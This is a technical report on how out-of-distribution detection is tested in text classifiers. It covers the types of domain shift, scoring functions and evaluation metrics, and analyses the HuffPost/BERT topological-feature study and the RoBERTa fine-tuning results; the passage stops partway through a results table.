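# Near-domain, far-domain and same-domain shift: how out-of-distribution detection is tested in text classifiers

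## The three kinds of shift and how a detector is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model does not resemble the model's training data. For text, the model is usually a classifier, which assigns each text one label from a fixed list. The label might be the topic of a news story or the purpose of a customer's request. The classifier assigns a label even when none fits. If a customer asks a flight-booking system for meal vouchers, the system files the request under one of its booking labels. An OOD detector runs beside the classifier and flags such texts so that a person can look at them or the system can ask the user to rephrase. Texts that share the training data's source and classes are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD.

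Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the name "out-of-distribution detection" in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). They fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They also set the pattern for testing detectors by using a second, existing dataset as the out-of-distribution inputs, rather than collecting strange ones. This method takes little work and is easy to repeat, and researchers still use it, but a detector's result depends on which second dataset the tester picks.

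### A news classifier and three outside texts

Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023), in *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*, built a test that shows the choices side by side. Their in-distribution data are headlines and abstracts from the "Politics" and "Entertainment" sections of the news site HuffPost, and the classifier has to tell the two sections apart. The out-of-distribution text comes from three places.

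In *far-domain shift*, the OOD text comes from another dataset with a different subject, genre or task. For a classifier trained on HuffPost news, IMDB film reviews written by members of the public are an example. In *near-domain shift*, the OOD text comes from another dataset that resembles the training data in subject or task, such as article summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, which are also news but come from other outlets. In *same-domain shift*, the OOD text comes from the same dataset or domain but belongs to classes withheld from training. If HuffPost's "Business" section is withheld, for example, its articles share the training data's outlet and house style, and only the class is new.

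The words "far" and "near" describe how the tester chose the text and do not guarantee any particular distance inside a model. A film review differs from a news abstract in length, tone and grammar, but it shares a lot of vocabulary with entertainment news, so a detector that responds mainly to topic may place it close to the training data. The three cases also differ in what happens when the detector fails to flag a text. If it misses the business story, the classifier will give the story a wrong label, because none of its labels is correct. If it misses a CNN article about Congress, the classifier may well still choose the correct label, "Politics".

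Whether a text is OOD also depends on the classifier's task. Developers build modern text classifiers by taking a language model pre-trained on a very large body of general text and fine-tuning it, or training it further, on the ID data. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) defines ID data by the task dataset, not the pre-training text. A film review can therefore be OOD for the news classifier even if the language model was pre-trained on thousands of film reviews.

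Some researchers doubt that distant text makes a useful test. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) excluded OOD text from a different task because, they argue, users mostly know what a system is for. They sort the remaining cases differently, by whether the shift changes the features that determine the label (semantic shift) or only other features, such as style and source.

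### Rival names

None of these names is standard, and "near" is the least standard of them. *Navigating the Unknown* (Sali and Toraman, 2025) studies systems that match a customer's message to an intent, meaning what the customer wants done. It uses "near-OOD" for messages from the same domain whose intents the system does not cover, and notes that other researchers call this "In-Domain and Out-of-Scope". *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) likewise uses "near-OOD" when ID and OOD texts come from the same dataset but differ in class. In the news example, this usage would make the business story near-OOD, whereas Pollano and colleagues reserve "near" for the CNN article. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) includes both kinds in its "Near-OOD" group, which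 contains withheld classes of a HuffPost dataset and Twitter posts on similar topics.

| | Distant dataset | Similar dataset | Withheld classes, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollano and colleagues | far out-of-domain | near out-of-domain | same-domain |
| Uppaal and colleagues | out-of-domain | out-of-domain | same-domain |
| Baran and colleagues | Far-OOD | Near-OOD | Near-OOD |
| Sali and Toraman | far-OOD | far-OOD | near-OOD |
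| Shaheen and Mendelson | far-OOD | no separate name | near-OOD |

A sentence such as "the detector does well on near-OOD text" can thus be true in one paper and false in another, even if the papers agree on the facts. From here on, this report follows Pollano and colleagues. It uses "near-domain" for a different but similar dataset and counts withheld classes as "same-domain", whatever the original paper calls them.

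Each kind of shift varies in severity. For same-domain shift, the severity depends on which classes the tester withholds. *Text Meets Topology* (2025) controls this by prompting a language model to withhold either classes that closely resemble some of the remaining ones or classes that differ from them as much as possible. For a news classifier that keeps "Entertainment", withholding a comedy section would presumably make a harder test than withholding a travel section.

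*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) lists two ways to build a test set from existing data, withholding classes and borrowing another corpus, and a third in which crowd workers label OOD samples by hand. CLINC150, a widely used set of requests to a digital assistant, contains 1,200 such out-of-scope queries alongside its 150 supported intents.

### A detector is a score and a threshold

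Almost every detector has the same two parts. A scoring function $S$ turns a text $x$ into a single number, and a threshold $\lambda$ turns the number into a decision:

$$
G(x)=\begin{cases}\text{ID} & \text{if } S(x)\ge\lambda\\ \text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x)<\lambda\end{cases}
$$

By convention, the developer sets $\lambda$ so that a large share of ID texts, usually 95%, scores above it. This requires no OOD text. Some people instead train a second classifier on examples of OOD text, but Pollano and colleagues object that nobody can know in advance what OOD text will look like, and Lang and colleagues warn that a small sample biases the detector towards the kinds of OOD text it contains.

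The four scores below are common in tests on text, although the last three come from papers whose experiments used images. Two of the scores use the classifier's output. The classifier computes a raw number, the logit $f_i(x)$, for each of its $K$ classes, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, and is just the probability of the top class:

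$$
S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k\, p(y=k\mid x)=\max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}
$$

The score depends on how clearly one class beats the others. The digit classifier gave its top class a probability of 91% on noise, but the score can still be useful because detection depends only on the order of the scores, and most real digits got even higher probabilities.

**The energy score** comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They define the energy of an input as

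$$
E(x)=-T\log\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}
$$

and use its negative, $S_{\text{energy}}(x)=-E(x)$, as the score. $T$ is a constant called the temperature, and with $T=1$ the score is close to the largest logit whenever one logit dominates. It responds to the overall size of the logits, which softmax throws away. Suppose a two-class news classifier gives one text the logits 9 and 3 and another text the logits 4 and −2. The gap is 6 both times, so MSP is 0.998 for both texts. The energy scores are about 9.0 and 4.0.

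The two scores are linked by a short identity. Taking the logarithm of MSP at $T=1$ gives

$$
\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=f^{\max}(x)+E(x)
$$

where $f^{\max}$ is the largest logit. For ID inputs the largest logit tends to be high and the energy tends to be low, so the two terms pull against each other and part of the signal cancels. Liu and colleagues give a case from image data: a familiar photograph and an outside picture of a house number received softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

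However, training can leave some classes with larger logits overall, even for inputs that offer no stronger evidence, as *TriScore* (2026) points out. If the news classifier's "Politics" logits are generally high, an out-of-distribution text with some political content can score above an in-distribution entertainment story. *TriScore*, which still treats the energy score as a standard baseline, subtracts each class's average ID logit before computing the energy.

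The other two scores ignore the output and work on the embedding, the vector by which the language model represents a text.

**K-nearest-neighbour (KNN) distance** compares the new text with individual ID texts. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every embedding to length one, giving a vector $z$, and measure how far the new text lies from its $k$-th closest ID neighbour $z_{(k)}$:

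$$
S_{\text{KNN}}(x)=-\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert_2
$$

The $k$-nearest-neighbour score depends on how sparse the ID data is around an input, regardless of the data's overall shape. The value of $k$ is tuned. Pollano and colleagues use 5, while Sun and colleagues use 50 for one image dataset and 200 for another.

**Mahalanobis distance** compares the new text with whole classes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how widely ID embeddings spread around their class means in each direction. With $h(x)$ for the embedding of $x$, the score is

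$$
S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\max_c\, -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)
$$

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text's embedding is from the closest class centre, in units of the normal spread. Suppose embeddings have two independent coordinates, and ID texts have a standard deviation of 2 along the first and 0.5 along the second. A text 2 units from the centre along the first coordinate has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1, while a text 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of 16, even though their Euclidean distances are equal.

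This scaling assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Sun and colleagues tested the embeddings of an image classifier for normality, and every class failed. KNN distance makes no such assumption and needs no class labels, but it requires storing all the ID embeddings. Both distances can also be used with a language model that hasn't been fine-tuned, since neither needs a classifier's output.

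Uppaal and colleagues and Pollano and colleagues print the Mahalanobis score without its minus sign, so a larger score means a less familiar text. But in the decision rule they print with it, a larger score means a more familiar text. The rule works only with the minus sign restored.

### Measuring how well the scores separate

Take eight texts, four ID and four OOD, and suppose a detector gives them these scores:

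| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID texts | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| OOD texts | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The most common measure is **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID texts accepted against the share of OOD texts accepted as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel also describe the area as the probability that a randomly chosen ID text scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD text. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The eight texts form 16 pairs of one ID and one OOD text. The ID texts at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 each score higher than all four OOD texts, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them, so AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

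AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but less informative about any detector in use. **FPR95** is the share of OOD texts a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID texts. (A "false positive" here is an OOD text taken for ID, since ID is the positive class.) With only four ID texts, accepting 95% means accepting all four, which lowers the threshold to 0.4. The OOD texts at 0.6 and 0.5 then pass as well, so FPR95 is 0.5 even though the detector has a respectable AUROC.

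The gap between AUROC and FPR95 also appears in larger samples. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with the energy score on an image classifier, average FPR95 over six outside datasets fell from 51% to 33%, while average AUROC rose by about one point. On one of the six, a set of texture photographs, the energy score had a better FPR95 than MSP (52.8% against 59.3%) but a worse AUROC (85.2% against 88.5%). AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose, and FPR95 depends heavily on the few ID texts with the lowest scores.

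The choice of OOD dataset can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Sun and colleagues compared KNN and Mahalanobis distance on the same image classifier. Mahalanobis distance had the lower FPR95 on pictures of house numbers (9%, against 28% for KNN), but KNN had the lower FPR95 on photographs of places (48%, against 84%). KNN did better on average across five datasets, but Mahalanobis distance would have looked better in a test that used only the house numbers.

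**AUPR**, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common each kind of text is. Recall is the share of positive texts that the detector finds, and precision is the share of texts it labels positive that really are positive. AUPR-IN treats ID texts as the positives, and AUPR-OUT treats OOD texts as the positives. AUPR-IN for the eight texts is the average of the precision at each ID text, counting down from the highest score: 1, 1, 1 and 4/6, which average to 0.92. If each OOD text appeared ten times, AUROC and FPR95 would not change, because the distribution of scores within each group would be the same. But the last precision would drop from 4/6 to 4/24, and AUPR-IN would fall to 0.79.

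An AUPR therefore means little unless the reader knows the proportions of in-distribution and out-of-distribution text in the test set. In one test, Hendrycks and Gimpel gave weblog text to a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*. AUROC was 61% and AUPR-IN was 88%, but a random detector would have scored an AUPR-IN of 86% on the same mixture.

Some papers report a rate other than FPR95, so a figure labelled only "error at 95%" is ambiguous. Arora and colleagues report FAR95, the share of *ID* texts wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD texts. In the worked example, catching every OOD text requires a threshold just above 0.6, which wrongly flags only the ID text at 0.4. FAR95 is therefore 0.25, while FPR95 is 0.5 for the same detector and scores. Lee and colleagues report the complement of FPR95, the share of OOD inputs correctly rejected, so their rise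 from 45.6% to 90.9% on one pair of image datasets is a fall in FPR95 from 54.4% to 9.1%.

A system that outputs only a label, with no score, has no curve to measure. This is usually the case when a large language model chooses from a list of intents that includes "none of these". Sali and Toraman therefore report the share of OOD messages caught, along with F1, which combines precision and recall.

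### Detection, adaptation and abstention

OOD detection tries to flag unfamiliar text, whereas *domain adaptation* tries to make the classifier work on it. Developers using domain adaptation have some text from the new source, usually without labels, and assume that the classes stay the same. *Domain generalisation* has the same aim, but its developers have no text from the new source. Either method might help HuffPost's classifier sort CNN's politics and entertainment stories, but neither helps with the business story, because the classifier has no label for it.

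Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the CNN story. Lang and colleagues define OOD detection by new classes, which excludes a political story from another outlet. Arora and colleagues count it as OOD but acknowledge the difficulty. In one of their tests, a sentiment classifier fine-tuned on sentences from film reviews labelled business reviews with 94.4% accuracy, slightly better than its 93.8% on film reviews. A detector that flagged every business review would have been right about the source but would have discarded many correct answers. Arora and colleagues suggest adaptation for cases like this and reserve detection for settings such as healthcare, where a wrong answer does much more harm than a withheld one. A high detection score, especially on near-domain shift, therefore does not always mean that the detector is useful to the people who run the classifier.

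*Selective prediction* means abstaining whenever the classifier is likely to be wrong, whether the text is ID or OOD. A classifier may mislabel an ID text, such as a HuffPost story about an actor who runs for governor, and correctly label an OOD one, such as the CNN story. Because MSP is used for both selective prediction and OOD detection, it is easy to mistake success at one for success at the other. *AP-OOD* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that generate text, between flagging unfamiliar inputs and identifying prompts that a model is unlikely to answer truthfully.

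Hendrycks and Gimpel measured error detection and out-of-distribution detection separately, and which scored higher depended on the dataset. On a collection of newsgroup posts with five of the 20 subjects withheld, maximum softmax probability (MSP) separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 89%, but familiar subjects from withheld ones with only 75%. On IMDB film reviews, its AUROC was 82% for detecting errors and 95% for telling those reviews from reviews of consumer products.

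## A news classifier tested against all three kinds of shift

Pollano and colleagues published their HuffPost test in 2023 and presented a revised version at an AI safety workshop in 2024. They fine-tuned the classifier on a sample of 30,000 politics and entertainment items, and their validation and test sets held 1,000 texts. They kept the ID data fixed and changed the OOD text, using first film reviews, then CNN and Daily Mail summaries, and finally HuffPost business items.

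They also tested the detector with two representations of a text, both taken from BERT, a small language model pre-trained on books and English Wikipedia. One is BERT's usual embedding, and the other describes the shape of the connections BERT makes between words. Film reviews were the easiest of the three OOD sets for the detector that used the connections, but the hardest for the detector that used the embedding from a fine-tuned BERT.

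### From an attention map to a list of numbers

BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a token called CLS at the start. Twelve layers then update a vector of 768 numbers for each token. The **CLS embedding** is the final vector for the CLS token. Because CLS doesn't represent any word in the text, developers use its vector as a summary of the whole text.

The **topological features** come from inside the layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, 144 in all, and each head decides how much every token should draw on every other token. For a text of $n$ tokens, a head computes an $n \times n$ table of weights, its attention map:

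$$
A=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW^Q)(XW^K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)
$$

$X$ holds the token vectors entering the layer, $W^Q$ and $W^K$ are learned matrices, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The entry $a_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ in the update of token $i$, and each row sums to one.

Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, were the first to describe such maps with topology, the branch of mathematics that studies how things connect regardless of their exact shape. They used it to recognise machine-written text. Pollano and colleagues took their version of the graph from Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*. Each token becomes a point, and the distance between two tokens is

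$$
d_{ij}=1-\max(a_{ij},a_{ji})
$$

so strong attention in either direction puts two tokens close together.

A graph needs a rule for which tokens count as linked, and any single cut-off would be arbitrary. The method therefore runs through all of them. It starts with unlinked tokens and raises the cut-off, adding the shortest edges first, until every token is linked to every other. This sequence of growing graphs is a *filtration*. Suppose one head reads the headline "Senate passes budget bill", and ignore the special tokens:

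| Cut-off | Edges added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | four separate tokens |
| 0.4 | Senate–passes | three groups |
| 0.5 | budget–bill | two groups |
| 0.7 | passes–bill | one group |
| 0.8 | Senate–budget | a loop opens through all four tokens |
| 0.9 | Senate–bill, passes–budget | the loop fills in |

Every structure in the table has a lifetime, from the cut-off at which it appears to the one at which it disappears. Separate groups are structures of dimension 0. Three of them end, with lifetimes of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and the last group never does. The loop is a hole, a structure of dimension 1, with a lifetime of 0.1. Dimensions 2 and 3 cover hollow spaces that need more tokens. (Pollano and colleagues write that a hole appears once three tokens connect. In the Vietoris-Rips filtration they use, three mutually linked tokens form a filled triangle at once, so the smallest hole takes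 four.)

Two kinds of summary turn the lifetimes into features. *Persistence entropy* measures how evenly the lifetimes $\ell_i$ are spread, with $L$ as their sum:

$$
H=-\sum_i \frac{\ell_i}{L}\log_2\frac{\ell_i}{L}
$$

For the three groups that end, $H$ is 1.55, close to the maximum of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ for three lifetimes. *Amplitude* measures how large the lifetimes are. Pollano and colleagues compute a "bottleneck" amplitude, which depends only on the longest lifetime, and a "Wasserstein" amplitude, which combines all of them.

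Each head has three numbers, one entropy and two amplitudes, in each of four dimensions. That makes 12 numbers per head and 1,728 for all 144 heads. None of these numbers identifies the words in the text, so "Studio cancels superhero film" would have the same features as the Senate headline if it produced the same attention weights.

Pollano and colleagues score each representation by both KNN distance and Mahalanobis distance, taking the neighbours and class centres from the 1,000 ID validation texts. Before scoring, they rescale every feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on those texts, which gives all features equal weight in the KNN distance.

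### Three orders of difficulty

Each cell gives AUROC (higher is better), then FPR95 (lower is better).

| OOD text | Features | Pre-trained, KNN | Pre-trained, Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned, KNN | Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (far) | topological | 0.940 / 9.0% | 0.940 / 11.2% | 0.958 / 8.4% | 0.950 / 12.4% |
| | CLS | 0.680 / 87.5% | 0.799 / 70.4% | 0.771 / 91.6% | 0.814 / 85.2% |
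| CNN/Daily Mail (near) | topological | 0.572 / 89.0% | 0.563 / 90.8% | 0.551 / 90.9% | 0.521 / 92.7% |
| | CLS | 0.875 / 59.1% | 0.897 / 44.5% | 0.947 / 21.5% | 0.949 / 20.8% |
| Business (same) | topological | 0.527 / 92.9% | 0.543 / 92.1% | 0.570 / 92.3% | 0.568 / 92.5% |
| | CLS | 0.580 / 92.1% | 0.638 / 87.8% | 0.884 / 43.1% | 0.885 / 42.4% |

The topological detector flags about nine in ten IMDB film reviews but does little better than guessing on both kinds of news. With the CLS embedding, the CNN and Daily Mail summaries are always the easiest set to detect. Business stories are the hardest before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains BERT to separate news topics, which raises the AUROC for business stories from 0.638 to 0.885 under Mahalanobis distance, and the film reviews become the hardest set. A tester who ran only the IMDB comparison would choose the topological detector, which would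 then accept more than 90% of the business stories as in-distribution.

Fine-tuning worsened the CLS detector's FPR95 on film reviews under both scores but raised its AUROC, from 0.680 to 0.771 with KNN and from 0.799 to 0.814 with Mahalanobis distance. More reviews than before scored above the least familiar 5% of news items, even though a typical review ranked lower against a typical news item. These figures, reported by Pollano and colleagues, only partly support their statement that fine-tuning made the detector worse on film reviews.

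### Sentence structure and topic

To explain the pattern, Pollano and colleagues looked at the texts on which each detector did best and worst. The film reviews that the topological detector flagged most confidently look odd. One strings its clauses together with long runs of dots. Another presents a film as a timeline of single words, "Laugh", "Smirk" and "Yawn", separated by asterisks and leftover HTML codes.

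The same detector's worst misses were CNN and Daily Mail summaries written in ordinary news sentences. The nearest HuffPost neighbour to a report on a dust storm in Belarus was a story about Donald Trump's proposed cuts to foreign food aid. For a report on a Porsche crash, it was a story about Trump signing a sexual-assault bill. The texts in each pair share a length and a sentence pattern, but their subjects have nothing in common.

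The CLS detector made the opposite mistake. It placed a request for forgotten television series on DVD, posted as a review, next to HuffPost's round-up of DVD reissues, and a review with praise for Catherine Zeta-Jones's looks next to an article on *Erin Brockovich* and Julia Roberts's performance in it. IMDB differs in source and style, but its subject is one of the two the classifier was trained on. The label "far" here describes source and genre, while the CLS embedding mostly reflects topic.

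A few extreme cases chosen after the fact are weak evidence for a general rule, but an earlier experiment also supports it. Kushnareva and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict properties of a sentence from the topological features of single attention heads. The classifiers could still predict the sentence's length and the depth of its grammatical tree from some heads' features, but on most tasks about meaning they were much less accurate than classifiers that used the heads' original output.

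This account doesn't fully fit Perez and Reinauer's results. They trained a neural network to classify IMDB reviews as positive or negative from only the topology of BERT's attention maps. With the same distance rule as in the HuffPost test, the network reached 89% to 91% accuracy, compared with about 92% for BERT itself. Sentiment depends on meaning, so the topology does capture some meaning. Accuracy also tended to rise as they fine-tuned BERT for longer, which is hard to reconcile with Pollano and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning leaves the topology largely unchanged.

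The two findings can both hold, because the experiments used the features differently. Perez and Reinauer kept more information about the lifetimes than 12 summary numbers can hold, and their network could learn from labelled examples which heads mattered. On a grammar task, they could discard all but ten of the 144 heads without losing accuracy. The distance score isn't trained to pick out useful heads. If only a handful of heads respond to topic, their signal gets lost among well over a thousand equally weighted features. The HuffPost result is therefore evidence about topological features combined with an untrained distance, and weaker evidence about what attention maps contain.

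A more direct check, which Pollano and colleagues did not run, would keep the vocabulary the same and change only the structure. *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes test sets that do this by shuffling the words of texts from the same domain as the ID texts. If the structural account is right, the topological detector should catch shuffled HuffPost stories much more often than business stories.

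### How firm the numbers are

Some of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. When AUROC is close to 0.5, its standard error with $m$ ID texts and $n$ OOD texts is approximately

$$
\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}
$$

which is 0.013 for 1,000 texts on each side. A 95% interval therefore extends about 0.025 in both directions. The topological detector's 0.527 on business items barely clears chance, and its 0.521 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries after fine-tuning does not. It scores higher on the summaries than on the business items before fine-tuning and lower afterwards, so there is no good reason to call either set harder for it. The rise from 0.799 to 0.814 for CLS on film reviews is also within the noise. The large gaps, such as 0.940 against 0.799 on film reviews and 0.563 against 0.897 on the summaries, are many times the standard error.

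This calculation covers only the chance in which texts were sampled. Fine-tuning also involves chance, and Pollano and colleagues report no repeated runs. A larger sample also can't make up for having a single ID dataset and one OOD dataset for each kind of shift. The CLS detector probably struggled with IMDB in large part because "Entertainment" was a training class. A classifier trained on "Politics" and "Business" would have seen far less film vocabulary, and the same reviews might have been easy to flag.

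The near-domain set has a similar complication. CNN and the Daily Mail cover subjects such as dust storms and car crashes, so their summaries differ from the HuffPost data in subject as well as outlet. The CLS detector may have responded only to the change in subject, so its AUROC of 0.949 shows little about how well it would detect a CNN story on Congress.

The Mahalanobis figures for the topological features are also in doubt because Pollano and colleagues estimated the covariance matrix from 1,000 validation texts, too few to give an invertible matrix for 1,728 features. Their software must have dropped some features or used a substitute for the inverse, and they do not say which. KNN distance does not need a covariance matrix and gives almost the same AUROCs, so the main pattern still holds.

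BERT's CLS embedding may also have been a weak baseline. As Pollano and colleagues acknowledge, BERT's developers warned that it is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model pre-trained on more varied text. They used pre-trained CLS embeddings and Mahalanobis distance, and tested background shift, where the source or style changes but the classes stay the same. FPR95 averaged 61% with BERT and 30% with RoBERTa.

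In one of those tests, the ID texts were single sentences from film reviews and the OOD texts were full IMDB reviews. The RoBERTa detector accepted only 0.01% of the IMDB reviews as ID. Both sets were about film, so the embedding must have carried information about form, even if only about length, since the IMDB reviews were about 12 times as long. CLS embeddings can therefore capture style, and a better encoder could reduce or eliminate the topological features' lead on IMDB.

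### Combining structure and meaning

Since the two detectors fail on different texts, an obvious next step is to use both. Kushnareva and colleagues proposed combining topological and semantic features in 2021, and Pollano and colleagues repeated the suggestion. Research on attention topology has mostly addressed other problems. *TopFormer* (Uchendu, Le and Lee, 2023) combines both kinds of feature to identify which language model wrote a text. In *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices*, Kostenok, Cherniavskii and Zaytsev (2023) trained a small network on topological features to predict when BERT's answer is wrong. It beat maximum softmax probability and Mahalanobis distance on grammar judgement and machine-written text detection, but the aim was to abstain from likely errors rather than to recognise unfamiliar text.

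More recent work applies the idea to detecting false statements by large language models. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) measures how loosely a model's answer connects to the source documents in its prompt. Averaging over ten selected attention heads was enough, and the same heads worked across datasets. *HalluZig* (2026) follows the attention graph from layer to layer, which requires a filtration that can remove edges as well as add them. None of these works tests the combined OOD detector that Pollano and colleagues had in mind.

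Computing time is one practical obstacle. In Perez and Reinauer's 2022 experiments, a filtration that fills in triangles, as the HuffPost one does, took 20 times as long as BERT's prediction.

The closest tested combination leaves topology out. Chen and colleagues found that pre-trained embeddings were better at detecting background shift and fine-tuned embeddings were better at detecting new classes, so they averaged the two Mahalanobis distances:

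$$
S(x)=-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{D_{\text{pre}}(x)-\mu_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}+\frac{D_{\text{ft}}(x)-\mu_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right)
$$

$D_{\text{pre}}$ and $D_{\text{ft}}$ are a text's distances in the pre-trained and fine-tuned models, and each $\mu$ and $\sigma$ is the mean and standard deviation of that distance on ID validation texts. Without this standardisation, the model with the larger distances would dominate the average. They tested the score with RoBERTa on eight pairs of ID and OOD data, four for each kind of shift, and averaged over five training runs. These are the FPR95 figures:

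| Score | Background shift | New classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained distance | 29.9% | 70.7% | 50.3% |
| Fine-tuned distance | 81.0% | 33.9% | 57.4% |
| Average of both | 36.9% | 36.1% | 36.5% |

The combined score is slightly worse than the better single distance on each kind of shift, but it avoids the very bad results. Chen and colleagues also tried concatenating or averaging the embeddings before computing a distance, but this raised FPR95 on new classes by about 20 percentage points. This suggests that topological and CLS features would also work better with a separate distance for each than when joined into one long vector.

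Even so, the gain on the HuffPost test might be modest. Suppose the two scores are independent and bell-shaped, with the same spread for ID and OOD text. The AUROC of their standardised average is then

$$
\Phi\left(\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)
$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the values at which $\Phi$ equals each detector's own AUROC. With the fine-tuned Mahalanobis figures, this gives about 0.96 on film reviews, 0.88 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.83 on business items. The CLS detector alone scored 0.81, 0.95 and 0.89. Adding the topological score would thus fix the film reviews and make both kinds of news harder to catch, because on news it contributes almost nothing but noise. Giving it less weight would reduce the damage, but choosing the right weight requires knowing what kind of OOD text will arrive.

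## Pre-trained and fine-tuned RoBERTa: opposite results across and within domains

In the HuffPost test, fine-tuning BERT made its CLS embedding much more useful for detecting withheld business stories but hardly more useful for detecting film reviews. Uppaal and colleagues studied that difference directly, using more datasets and RoBERTa instead of BERT. They left one copy of pre-trained RoBERTa unchanged, fine-tuned other copies on the ID data, and ran the same distance-based detectors on all of them. With the pre-trained copy, the detectors caught almost every text from other datasets but missed most articles from withheld classes. Fine-tuning made detection worse on the other datasets and better on the withheld classes.

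### Nine pairs of datasets

In seven of the nine pairs, the ID data is 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups on 20 subjects. Their OOD texts are IMDB film reviews, single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), HuffPost news items, image captions (Multi30K), out-of-scope requests from CLINC150, and two collections of sentences for testing logical inference (MNLI and RTE). The RTE sentences come from news and Wikipedia. Most of these shifts are plainly far-domain, but the one to HuffPost, which also has topic labels, is arguably near-domain.

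The eighth pair has IMDB as the ID data and SST-2 as the OOD data. Both consist of film reviews labelled positive or negative, so this is a background shift.

To test same-domain shift, Uppaal and colleagues split the classes of the HuffPost dataset into two groups and withheld one, which includes "Sports", "Travel" and "Weddings". They kept near-duplicate classes such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" in the same group. Otherwise, some withheld articles would effectively have belonged to a class that was not withheld.

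They call detection with the pre-trained model "zero-shot" because the model isn't trained any further, but the detector still needs ID texts to compare new texts with.

### Three ways to fine-tune

**Cross-entropy** is the standard training objective for classifiers. It penalises the classifier by the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct label:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i)
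$$

A post contributes 0.11 if the classifier gives its true subject a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

**Task-adaptive pre-training (TAPT)** adds a stage before cross-entropy training. RoBERTa was originally pre-trained to predict masked words, and TAPT continues that training on the ID texts, without labels, for three epochs (passes through the data).

**Supervised contrastive learning** acts on the embeddings. It pulls each text towards others of its class and away from the rest. For text $i$ in a training batch, the loss is

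$$
\ell_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}
$$

where $z$ is an embedding scaled to length one, $P(i)$ contains the other texts of the same class in the batch, and $A(i)$ contains all the other texts in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose a hockey post has a similarity of 0.9 to another hockey post and 0.5 to a post on politics. With $\tau=0.1$ the fraction is 0.98 and the loss is almost zero. With $\tau=0.7$ the fraction is only 0.64, so training keeps pushing the two subjects apart. Uppaal and colleagues added this loss to cross-entropy and gave it twice the weight.

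### Better on one side, worse on the other

Each cell gives FPR95 under Mahalanobis distance. The fine-tuned models had ten epochs of training.

| ID data | OOD data | Pre-trained | Cross-entropy | TAPT | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0.0% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| | MNLI | 0.0% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 15.6% |
| | Multi30K | 0.0% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 20.1% |
| | CLINC150 | 0.0% | 18.9% | 21.3% | 23.0% |
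| | HuffPost | 0.0% | 23.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
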